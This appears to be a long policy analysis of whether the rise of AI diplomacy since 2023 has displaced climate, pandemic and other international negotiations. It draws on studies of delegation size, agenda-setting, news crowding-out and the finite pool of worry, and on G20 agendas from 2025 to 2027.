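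A 2024 analysis by ecbi, the European Capacity Building Initiative, concluded that prestige and a fear of missing out explained more of the growth in government delegations than workload did. Delegations became much larger at conferences that heads of state attended, and at COP21 the average delegation was almost twice as large when its country's leader was there. Delegations to the mid-year technical sessions stayed about the same size. The secretariat's figures support this conclusion, since the number of government delegates tripled between 2014 and 2015, from 6,317 to 19,394, while the number of agenda items fell from 140 to 133.

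The initiative took the stable size of mid-year delegations as a sign that the workload had not fundamentally changed. The stable size could equally mean that small countries needed more people but couldn't pay for them, because mid-year sessions offer ministers little publicity and foreign ministries may be unwilling to spend more on these sessions.

Governments have discussed remedies for years. Proposals in UNFCCC (2025) included capping the number of extra events and asking countries to hold back from proposing new agenda items. UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), which the secretariat prepared for the June 2026 session, still listed the efficiency of the process as a matter for discussion.

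### What larger delegations gain

Researchers usually measure negotiating capacity by counting the names on official participant lists. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, did this for 112 countries with 11 million people or fewer, using the lists from 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019. They matched different spellings of the same person's name, removed support staff such as security officers, and sorted the remaining delegates by employer to separate officials from outside experts.

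Small countries' average delegation to the yearly conference grew from six officials in 1995–2007 to 18 in 2008–2019, while their average delegation to technical sessions grew from three to five. On average, 27 of the 112 countries missed each technical session and 13 missed each yearly conference, although almost all attended the most recent conferences.

Klöck and Castro draw on earlier studies to describe several practical advantages of larger delegations. They can cover simultaneous meetings, and one researcher counted at least 17 at once during COP20 in 2014. They can also work in shifts when talks continue overnight. The final meeting of COP17 in 2011 ended 36 hours late, and some delegates from poorer countries have to leave before the end to catch their flights home. A large team can assign each subject to someone who knows it well and has time to read the documents.

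Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, estimated that a country needs about 15 delegates to participate properly in a climate conference. They based this on the judgement of people who had attended, and acknowledge that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In one survey of negotiators from small island states, about three quarters wanted between four and ten delegates. A negotiator from one of the least developed countries thought ten was the minimum, and campaigners had seen delegations of about 17 struggle to keep up.

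By this standard, 31 countries sent too few delegates on average to the conferences from 2015 to 2023, and 105 countries, more than half of the total, sent 15 or fewer at least once. A UN trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country to attend the yearly conference, or three if the country is a least developed country or small island state. When six negotiating sessions run at once, three delegates can cover only half of them.

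### Experience, outside experts and coalitions

Small countries have some ways to make up for small delegations. Klöck and Castro tested whether these countries sent more experienced people, sent the same people each time, or added outside experts.

The clearest result was that the delegations with the most experienced members, who had attended almost every meeting since 1995, were very small. Among delegations of more than about ten people, average experience fell with size. Smaller delegations were also more likely to bring back people from the previous meeting, especially at the yearly conferences. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands deliberately kept the same teams to retain experience. But a delegation of two can lose most of its experience when one person retires.

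Delegations varied more in their use of outside experts, such as academics and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Wealthy countries' delegations included few of them. The least developed countries and small islands relied on them most, particularly in delegations of about ten officials, but many of the smallest delegations had none.

The study shows that some small countries use these methods, but it doesn't test whether the methods gave them more influence over decisions. The results also varied greatly from one meeting to the next, and Klöck and Castro did not control for national income or the distance delegates had to travel.

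Small countries also share the work through coalitions such as the Alliance of Small Island States, much as regional groups do in Geneva. Klöck and colleagues conclude that this only partly makes up for having few staff. A coalition's compromise may be far from what a particular member wants, and members with few staff also have less influence inside the coalition.

### The limits of counting heads

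Participant lists are a crude measure of negotiating capacity because many people on them don't negotiate. The lists include security and logistics staff, journalists, and representatives of companies and campaign groups whom governments have accredited. Klöck and Castro removed the non-negotiators they could identify, but some entries gave no job title or employer.

The totals also vary too much from year to year to reflect a country's negotiating capacity. Rwanda sent 11 delegates to COP23 and 191 to COP28. Guinea sent 398 people to the Paris conference in 2015 and two to the technical session that followed a few months later.

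Income only loosely predicts delegation size. Klöck and colleagues found that delegation size had a correlation of 0.38 with income and 0.52 with population, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country, sent an average of 298 delegates, and Liechtenstein sent five. A government may also send few people because it has little interest in the subject. Large delegations don't guarantee success. Saudi Arabia's influence in the climate talks owed a good deal to one skilled and long-serving lead negotiator.

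For the same reasons, a country sending a smaller delegation to climate talks after it took up AI would be weak evidence that AI had crowded out climate diplomacy. Attendance at technical sessions would be a better measure, because fewer leaders and guests attend them. Checking whether the same experienced negotiators kept coming back would be better still.

### Two pandemic texts at once, 2022–2024

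WHO members created congestion within a single organisation. In December 2021, they set up a negotiating body to write a new pandemic agreement. In May 2022, they asked a separate working group to amend the International Health Regulations, the binding rules for reporting and responding to outbreaks. Governments proposed more than 300 amendments. Both groups were open to every WHO member and had to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2024.

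Both groups discussed how poorer countries would get vaccines and medicines in an emergency and who would pay for better preparation. In a small mission, the same health diplomat often had to follow both. Smaller delegations complained that they couldn't prepare positions on two long texts at once, or attend all the informal groups that the negotiators split into.

The organisers responded by holding some meetings back to back. In July 2023 the negotiators of the agreement met for a week, the working group on the regulations met the week after, and the two held joint sessions in between. This prevented clashes and let experts from national capitals attend both meetings on one trip. But delegates had just as much to read, and they had no time between meetings to report home and get new instructions. In the last five weeks before the 2024 Assembly, one group or the other met every week.

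Only the amendments were ready in time. The Assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024 and gave the negotiators of the agreement up to another year. It adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. Members were able to finish it by leaving the PABS annex for later.

The amendments were also easier to bring into force. Under the regulations, amendments take effect automatically after a set period for every country that doesn't reject them, and these took effect in September 2025. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications and still lacks its annex.

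### Workload or conflict over benefits

The delays continued after the parallel talks ended in 2024, which helps to separate the effects of workload from those of disagreement.

| Period | Under negotiation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | Agreement and amendments | Members adopted the amendments; the agreement missed its deadline |
| June 2024 to May 2025 | Agreement | Members adopted it without the PABS annex |
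| Mid-2025 to May 2026 | PABS annex | Missed its deadline |
| From May 2026 | PABS annex | Due in May 2027 |

If members meet the current deadline, they will complete the whole package three years later than they first planned. Negotiating two texts at once can have directly caused only the first year of that delay. The two texts did compete for the same people before May 2024, and members finished the agreement within a year after talks on the amendments ended, which is consistent with a shortage of negotiating time. However, countries were already divided over pathogens and benefits in 2024, and they finished the agreement a year later only by postponing the hardest part of that dispute. The parallel talks therefore probably explain less than a third of the total delay.

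The remaining two years have more to do with the dispute itself. Ramakrishnan, who writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, reports that members were still divided in September 2026. Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen and then share samples and genetic data on request. Others wanted to do their own risk assessment first. Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that could cause serious outbreaks short of a pandemic, but would not promise vaccines or other products at that stage. One developing-country delegate said their government could not accept a duty to share unless benefits began in the early stages of an outbreak.

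A larger delegation would help a country argue its side of that disagreement but wouldn't settle it. Members agreed on the basic sequence, in which a country assesses the pathogen, notifies WHO, makes samples and data available through authorised bodies, and attaches permanent identifiers to them. They had not agreed whether any of these steps would be legally required, because that depends on the benefits.

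Workload still matters in the annex talks, which involve laboratory networks, genetic databases and contract law. The unresolved dispute also creates more work, as unfinished items do on climate agendas. The 30 days of PABS meetings between July and November 2026 took place because members had failed to agree by May. A small mission experiences this as a staff shortage, but the cause is a disagreement between governments.

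Members also disagree about how much the delay matters. One of the architects of the original agreement warned against further delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), in the same month that several delegations saw no reason to hurry. The extra time seemed to help in the autumn. The two-week July round had ended with two rival models still under discussion, but after an equally long round in November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members restated their aim of sending the annex to the Assembly in May 2027.

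## Does attention to one crisis reduce attention to another?

We can't use the history of environmental and health talks to separate the effect of a new subject from the effects of tight budgets and old disagreements. Studies of political attention come closer to isolating that effect. Some measure how leaders and international organisations divide their agendas between subjects. Others use sporting events, a pandemic or news headlines to test whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another. The results depend on what the researchers measured. Subjects compete for limited time on news broadcasts and limited space on leaders' agendas, but people who start worrying about one problem mostly keep worrying about the others.

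### How leaders' agendas change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the main theory in this field, *punctuated equilibrium*, in the early 1990s to explain American politics. According to the theory, governments can deal with only a few problems at once, and changing priorities takes effort because several people or institutions have to agree. The theory therefore predicts that officials will keep their existing priorities for long periods, overlooking early warnings until the pressure becomes too great, and then change a lot at once.

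Petya Alexandrova, Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans tested this on the European Council, where the heads of state or government of EU countries meet. The Council publishes written Conclusions after its formal meetings. The researchers sorted the more than 40,000 statements in the 112 Conclusions from 1975 to 2010 into 21 topics. Their study is a chapter of Alexandrova Petrova (2014), *Agenda Setting in the European Council*.

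Foreign affairs, the economy and the EU's own institutions took up almost half of the text over the whole period, but their combined share ranged from 27 to 77 per cent depending on the year. The environment had about 4 per cent. From one year to the next, the median change in a topic's share was a fall of about 11 per cent, but the average was a rise of 54 per cent because a few topics grew many times over. The largest rise was almost 3,000 per cent.

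A statistic called L-kurtosis measures how far changes in attention depart from smooth adjustment. It is higher when many changes are tiny and a few are enormous. If leaders adjusted steadily to events, the changes would fit a bell curve, which has an L-kurtosis of 0.123. The figure for the European Council was 0.33.

Leaders made room for the jumps in attention to some topics by cutting others, often by between 30 and 80 per cent in one year. They never dropped foreign affairs, the economy or the EU's institutions. The other 18 topics include health and the environment, and leaders left out most of the 18 several times. The agenda was narrowest in 1987, when leaders were arguing over the budget, regional funds and farm spending. They could agree on only one set of Conclusions that year, and gave less than 1 per cent of it to international affairs.

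Part of this apparent crowding out is arithmetic. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so one topic's share can't rise unless another's falls. Suppose leaders write 200 sentences one year, 20 of them on the environment, and 400 the next year, 30 of them on the environment. The environment's share has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per cent, although leaders wrote more about it.

Leaders can also add capacity by issuing longer Conclusions or calling extra meetings, as they did over Libya in 2011. From the 2000s they met more often, and fewer topics went a year without a mention. They also hand subjects to other bodies, so a topic may disappear from their text because officials elsewhere are working on it. Alexandrova's *What is your focus?* found that the European Council and the European Commission appear to specialise in different subjects, so counting the topics on only one of their agendas understates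 the EU's total capacity.

### Jumps in international organisations

*Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) found the same pattern in the UN, the EU, the African Union, the Organization of American States and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation between 1980 and 2015. An earlier version (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2016) used 18,523 decisions, including 10,517 General Assembly resolutions. L-kurtosis ranged from 0.228 in the EU to 0.355 in the UN.

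The researchers explained the differences with what they called institutional friction, which is greater when an organisation has more members, when members' interests differ more, and when more of them have to agree. The UN had the most friction. Its agenda was much less stable during the Cold War (L-kurtosis of 0.46) than after 1991 (0.22), and the researchers attributed the greater stability after 1991 to members' interests moving closer together. If rivalry between the United States and China is now pushing those interests apart, the theory predicts longer deadlocks at the UN and sharper jumps when they end.

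The correlation between friction and sudden change was 0.93, but in a sample of only five organisations. Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, repeated the analysis with 13 organisations and nearly 37,000 decisions and got 0.73. The EU had the smoothest agenda in the earlier work, but a more uneven one than ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, in the later work, which counted EU regulations and decisions as well as directives. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any one organisation's score.

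Organisations like the UN tend to ignore subjects like AI for years and then take them up in a rush. Human rights, security and economic development made up 67 per cent of General Assembly resolutions between 1980 and 2015. Science and technology made up 2 per cent, the environment 2 per cent, and health and social affairs 1 per cent. Attention to a topic this small can triple or quadruple in a year, and a summit or a scandal may explain the timing better than any change in the danger.

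Such a jump need not reduce attention to other topics much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI rises by 300 per cent, from 1 to 4 per cent of an agenda whose length stays the same. If every other topic shrinks in proportion, one that had 4 per cent falls to about 3.9. If leaders protect the main topics, which hold half of the agenda, and cut only the rest, a topic outside that half falls from 4 per cent to about 3.8. Another topic would lose a large share of its attention only if most of the cuts fell on one or two small subjects. That could happen if, say, the same ambassador or committee handled both those subjects and AI.

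The UN data can't show whether attention to one crisis reduces attention to another. The 2016 analysis measured jumps separately for only the five largest topics in each organisation and grouped the rest together, so it would not show technology resolutions rising at the expense of environmental ones. None of these agenda studies tests what caused a topic to lose space.

### The Olympics and disaster relief

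The clearest evidence that one event can cause a government to neglect another comes from American disaster relief. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance could respond only after an ambassador or another senior US diplomat formally declared a disaster. The declaration immediately released a small sum, up to $25,000 for most of the period, and allowed further aid to follow. About 19 per cent of the disasters received relief.

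The researchers wanted to explain why the United States responds differently to similar disasters, as it did to two storms in India. One killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. American television covered it, the ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and the victims received aid. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day as a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover it, the ambassador made no declaration, and the US government sent no relief.

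Two cases are weak evidence, and simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading. Worse disasters attract more journalists and more aid, so coverage and relief would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Officials who already want to send aid may also alert the press.

The Olympic Games get around this problem because their dates affect the news but have nothing to do with how badly a flood in Bangladesh has hurt people. The evening news lasted half an hour on ABC, CBS and NBC and an hour on CNN, and on an average day of the Games the networks carried 3.6 stories about them, which left less time for other news. If disasters during the Games receive less relief than equally severe disasters at other times, need can't be the reason, and reduced coverage is the most likely one. Economists call the Olympic dates an *instrument*, meaning something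 that changes the suspected cause and can affect the result only through that cause.

Eisensee and Strömberg built a second instrument, the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took 16 and a half minutes, the highest figure that year.

| Compared with an ordinary time | Chance of news coverage | Chance of US relief |
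|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the Olympics | 5 points lower | 6 points lower |
| Top three stories take 2.4 minutes longer | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |

Only 19 per cent of disasters received relief, so a fall of six percentage points is large. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of how much a news story raised the chance of relief. Using the exact figures, the estimate is about 74 percentage points for the top-three measure and 110 for the Olympics. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points, so the Olympics result shows how rough these estimates are. The main combined estimate was 68 points, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

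That estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet news day but not on a busy one. Across all disasters, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive help whatever else was on television, while many small landslides had no chance of receiving any.

Another possible explanation is that events like the Simpson trial distracted officials directly. The researchers removed the Olympics that had caused political disputes (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984) and got the same result. They also removed the third of each year's disasters that happened when the news was busiest, and got a similar but less precise result. If some officials were distracted anyway, that would still be crowding out, though not through news coverage.

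The study also found that the networks were about seven percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Related events seem to make each other more newsworthy, and an outbreak might do the same for the PABS talks.

Television also favoured sudden events. The networks covered about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After allowing for country and date, the researchers estimated that a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

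News outlets still have similar preferences. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose most after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less after floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold, which matter more for climate policy. Preventing a pandemic or slowing climate change rarely produces a dramatic event, so other news is more likely to crowd out these subjects than to crowd out an AI accident.

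### Climate concern during COVID-19

Psychologists have a related idea about the public, called the *finite pool of worry*. According to this idea, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it began suddenly and its causes were unrelated to public opinion on climate change.

Early signs from the pandemic supported the idea that one crisis reduces attention to another. Web searches for "climate change" soared after Greta Thunberg's speech at the UN in September 2019, but by the summer of 2020 searches on environmental issues had fallen to new lows, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). However, people may stop looking up a problem and still worry about it.

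For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But people talked about it less. The team also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK and found that the number about climate change fell between March 2019 and August 2020, The Psychologist reports.

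Surveying the same people twice rules out a change in the mix of respondents as the cause of the result, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the pandemic. Climate concern might have kept rising after the 2019 protests, so the pandemic could have crowded out some concern even if the level stayed flat.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured both attention and worry in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, 2023). They used social media, news coverage and people's own reports. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A large survey that followed Americans over time gave the same result. An early presentation of the work (Sisco, 2020) reported that attention to terrorism also fell.

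People who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about the climate. Some of them saw the two as connected, but this didn't fully explain the link. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. However, in tweets from 2019 to 2021, the language about climate change became less fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, which fits better with a finite pool of worry.

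The difference between worry and attention matters for diplomacy because governments often use opinion polls to set priorities. A poll may show that voters still care about the climate in a year when their ministers have spent much less time on it. Such a poll would be poor evidence that AI had not reduced diplomatic attention to climate.

### Warnings about AI catastrophe

A similar argument divides people who work on AI. Critics say that warnings about human extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and were then asked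 how concerned they were about different risks.

Participants were randomly assigned headlines, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

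Participants in the experiments could worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon must choose which to hold a hearing on. Reading a headline is also a much weaker experience than months of news coverage or lobbying. The result is good evidence against the claim that warnings change what the public cares about, but it is little evidence about budgets or agendas.

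*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes more broadly that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The disaster-relief results are a reason for caution, because the Olympics reduced flood victims' chance of aid without reducing anyone's sympathy for them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the distraction argument has to establish two things. Someone who blames extinction warnings for, say, a surge of investment in AI must show that the warnings caused the surge and that the surge drew effort away from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success attracted investment, which then raised fears about the future. It accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly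 play down current harms, or when technology executives oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

Evidence on institutions is still missing. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. An agency could neglect those harms even if all its staff worried about them.

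### What carries over to negotiators

The disaster-relief study comes closest to diplomacy, because ambassadors made the decisions. Its mechanism depends on fixed airtime. A half-hour broadcast can't run longer on a busy day, so every minute on the Olympics is taken from another story. Leaders' time and the UN's interpreted meetings are limited in much the same way, but a ministry can add staff within a year or two. Crowding out should therefore be strongest in weeks when meetings overlap, and weaker over several years.

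The average effect is also a poor guide to which subjects will lose attention. Just as the largest disasters received relief regardless of the news, a deadly new outbreak would get a health minister's attention even during an AI summit. A disputed paragraph on access to vaccines, which needs the same minister's approval but isn't urgent on any particular day, is much easier to put off.

Negotiations are also better protected from competing news than disaster relief is. An ambassador could decide not to declare a disaster if nobody in Washington was asking about it. The PABS talks have a timetable, appointed delegates and a deadline set by the World Health Assembly, so a busy week of AI news won't cancel a round. News is more likely to affect choices that governments make freely, such as whether a minister attends in person, whether a country offers extra money and whether anyone proposes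 a new initiative.

Researchers could adapt the Olympic design to test this, but the dates of AI meetings would make a poor instrument. Governments choose them with other diplomatic events in mind, and the AI Dialogue has to take place alongside another UN meeting. Sudden AI accidents would work better because diplomats don't choose their dates. Researchers could compare ministers' attendance at climate or pandemic talks in the weeks after such accidents with attendance in other weeks. The test would fail for talks that the accident affected. For example, an accident involving an autonomous weapon would probably bring more ministers to the CCW.

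## Has AI displaced climate, pandemics or arms control since 2023?

The Olympic Games made a good test because their dates have nothing to do with floods. AI's rise is harder to separate from other events because it coincided with the war in Ukraine, Donald Trump's return to the White House and deep cuts at the UN. A rougher test is still possible. If AI displaced another risk, attention to that risk should have fallen after AI's rise, the two should have needed the same people or meeting time, and no other cause should explain the fall just as well.

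By this test, AI probably didn't cause any of the large setbacks in climate, pandemic or nuclear diplomacy. The strongest apparent counterexample is the G20, whose American hosts dropped climate change in 2026 and kept AI.

### How much AI diplomacy has grown

Before November 2023, governments had no regular leaders' meeting on AI. Three years later, they had held four summits in one series, opened a UN forum and begun holding other, separate meetings.

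| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain | 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul | 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments |
| February 2025 | Paris | About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement; the United States and Britain declined |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India hosted the first summit of the series in a developing country |
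| July 2026 | Geneva | The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris | Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown, Barbados | A special summit on AI safety ended with a call to action |

The names of the AI summits changed as hosts moved from catastrophic risks towards investment and development. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Barbados put safety back in the title, but its summit also dealt with development. Participants wanted support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control and proposed regional pools of computer chips so that every country would have some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

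Signatories of the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents. The call set no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it, the technology site The Next Web reported. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

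The main AI meetings of 2026 took about ten working days: about a week for the New Delhi summit, two days for the Geneva Dialogue, and an assumed two for Bridgetown and one for the Paris signing. The NPT review conference took about 20 days, COP31 was meant to take ten, and the PABS rounds from July to November took 30, which together is about six times the AI total. These counts exclude preparatory meetings. They also understate AI's demands on leaders, because presidents and prime ministers attend AI summits, while officials do most of the work on the PABS annex.

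Another way to measure AI's rise would be to count how often leaders mention each subject in their General Assembly speeches and in G7 and G20 communiqués, but the counts could mislead. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued short statements instead of one long communiqué. One was about AI and another about wildfires, but none was about climate change itself. A count would show AI gaining on climate, but a simpler explanation than displacement is that Canada wanted to avoid an open dispute with the United States.

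The number of climate references also depends on how hard governments fought over the wording. *The U.S. G20 Presidency* (Sidiropoulos, 2025) describes how difficult it was to keep even some of the agreed language on climate and gender at the 2025 G20 summit. A short paragraph on climate may have taken negotiators more time than an undisputed page on AI.

### The G20 before the American presidency

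The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Its leaders agree on non-binding positions, which their governments then pursue at home or in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN. The presidency rotates every year.

Four developing countries, Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, held the G20 presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025. All four treated climate change as a development problem and pressed for more climate finance, according to *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (Romero and Patrick, 2025). By 2025 the G20 had 22 working groups, three task forces and 13 engagement groups through which businesses, unions, scientists and others send in proposals.

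AI has risen up the diplomatic agenda since 2023, and climate has stayed on it. In November 2025, G20 leaders in Johannesburg adopted a 122-point declaration that covered climate finance, debt relief, inequality and critical minerals. It also had a substantial passage on AI, which leaders said should be "human-centered" and "development-oriented". According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the G20 had never done so much to link AI governance to sustainable development. Every member endorsed the declaration except the United States, which boycotted the summit, and Argentina.

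The same document covered both AI and climate, but it was very long. A South African-led review of the G20's first 20 years found that members often failed to carry out their commitments when there was no immediate crisis, and that the growing agenda had made the group less focused. Critics of the expansion also object to the preparation, which takes more than a hundred meetings. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump’s 2026 G20 Agenda* cites one critic who argues that senior officials "waste weeks" negotiating texts when they could be having real conversations.

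If AI had kept taking up more of this crowded process, it might eventually have left less room for climate. Nobody can tell from the 2026 agenda whether it would have, because the new host scaled back the process for other reasons.

### What the United States cut, and why

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and chose three themes: removing regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy, and promoting innovation in AI and other new technologies. It set up four working groups, on trade, growth and deregulation, innovation, and energy, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. The public schedule listed meetings of leaders' chief negotiators (sherpas) and of finance ministers and central bankers, but none on health, education or development.

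James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, summed up the change by saying that climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability were out, while deregulation, energy and technology were in. AI gained a place in the same month that climate lost one, and such a visible apparent exchange is rare in diplomacy. But there are several reasons to doubt that AI's arrival caused climate's removal.

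The United States objected to climate language at the G20 before it took an interest in AI there. After Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, the other members often had to write climate paragraphs without it for the rest of his first term. Romero and Patrick recount that in 2025, before the United States had any control over the agenda, its delegation objected in preparatory meetings to the phrases "energy transition", "equity" and "universal healthcare". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called South Africa's theme of solidarity, equality and sustainability code for "DEI and climate change". These officials would have wanted climate off the agenda even without AI.

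The cuts also left room for a working group on climate, because the United States reduced the number of groups from South Africa's 22 to four. The review of the G20's first 20 years named climate and global health, along with finance, as areas where the forum could make a difference. A host following the review's advice to relieve an overloaded agenda would have kept those topics.

AI also has a small part in accounts of the negotiations. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites two delegation members who said that the Americans pressed the other G20 sherpas, meeting in Washington at the end of June 2026, to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. The Americans wanted immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" instead. The two delegates didn't list AI among these subjects. Both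 spoke anonymously and disliked the American approach, so their account is partial, but they had no obvious reason to leave AI out.

AI governance also lost part of its G20 agenda in 2026. The American innovation group was to identify principles that *promote* AI, and its aims included economic growth, manufacturing and public support for the technology. The ethical and development aims of the Johannesburg text did not fit. Work on the risks of AI was therefore in much the same position at the G20 as work on the risks of climate change. This is evidence against the idea that AI safety displaced climate, because AI safety did not gain the space that climate lost.

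Debt was a partial exception to the cuts. Lindsay listed it among the excluded subjects, and it was missing from the three themes, but the growth and deregulation group was still meant to work on debt transparency and restructuring. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had often asked for faster and clearer debt relief. Debt kept a place because the host wanted something from the talks on it, as it did from the talks on AI.

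Other members could pursue excluded subjects in other forums. The leaders of South Africa, Brazil and Spain had already proposed an international panel on inequality, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. An issue dropped from the G20 agenda loses a yearly chance to reach all the leaders at once. That matters a good deal for climate finance, but it doesn't end the UNFCCC negotiations.

### Miami, days before the summit

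The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family. Local experts expect Latin America and AI to be major topics (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). The hardest arguments over the draft declaration have been about trade.

Alexander Pankin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in early November that negotiators were building the G20 summit's final document around the main economic problems (Карпенко, 2026, *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*). They had not settled it by 4 December. According to the Russian newspaper Izvestia, the United States wanted to update world trade rules in a way that would legitimise Trump's tariffs, and other members objected (Базанов and Костина, 2026, *Заключить контакт*). Russia presented itself as seeking a compromise,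 so its officials may have made the dispute sound easier to mediate than it was.

War has also taken up some of the year. In April the finance ministers met for the first time since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. They spent the meeting largely on the conflict's economic effects and issued no joint statement. The American chair promised more talks on food and fertiliser, neither of which was among the three themes. Although the host had kept its list of subjects short, the war still took time from AI as well as from other subjects.

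The summit may also be less useful for negotiating than its guest list suggests. Trump doesn't expect Vladimir Putin to come, but expects 14 or 15 leaders from outside the G20, most of whom won't speak, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Putin Not Expected to Attend Miami G20* (2026). South Africa, the most active recent supporter of climate discussions at the G20, won't be there to ask for climate to return to the agenda because the United States has refused to invite it.

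### Britain's plan for 2027

The next presidency is a useful check because its host cares more about AI. If AI pushes climate and debt off the agenda, they should get even less room under that host.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI and has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact calls for human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government has to accept it, and Burnham was still asking for support at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

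Britain has also brought back subjects that the United States dropped. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October, its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for a "new deal on debt" and promised to use the presidency to pursue it. He was the first foreign secretary to attend as Britain's governor of the World Bank, a role that usually goes to the development minister, according to Finnerty and Farley's *At the IMF-World Bank Annuals* (2026). Burnham's contribution to *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), Global Governance Media's volume of leaders' articles, is called "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda".

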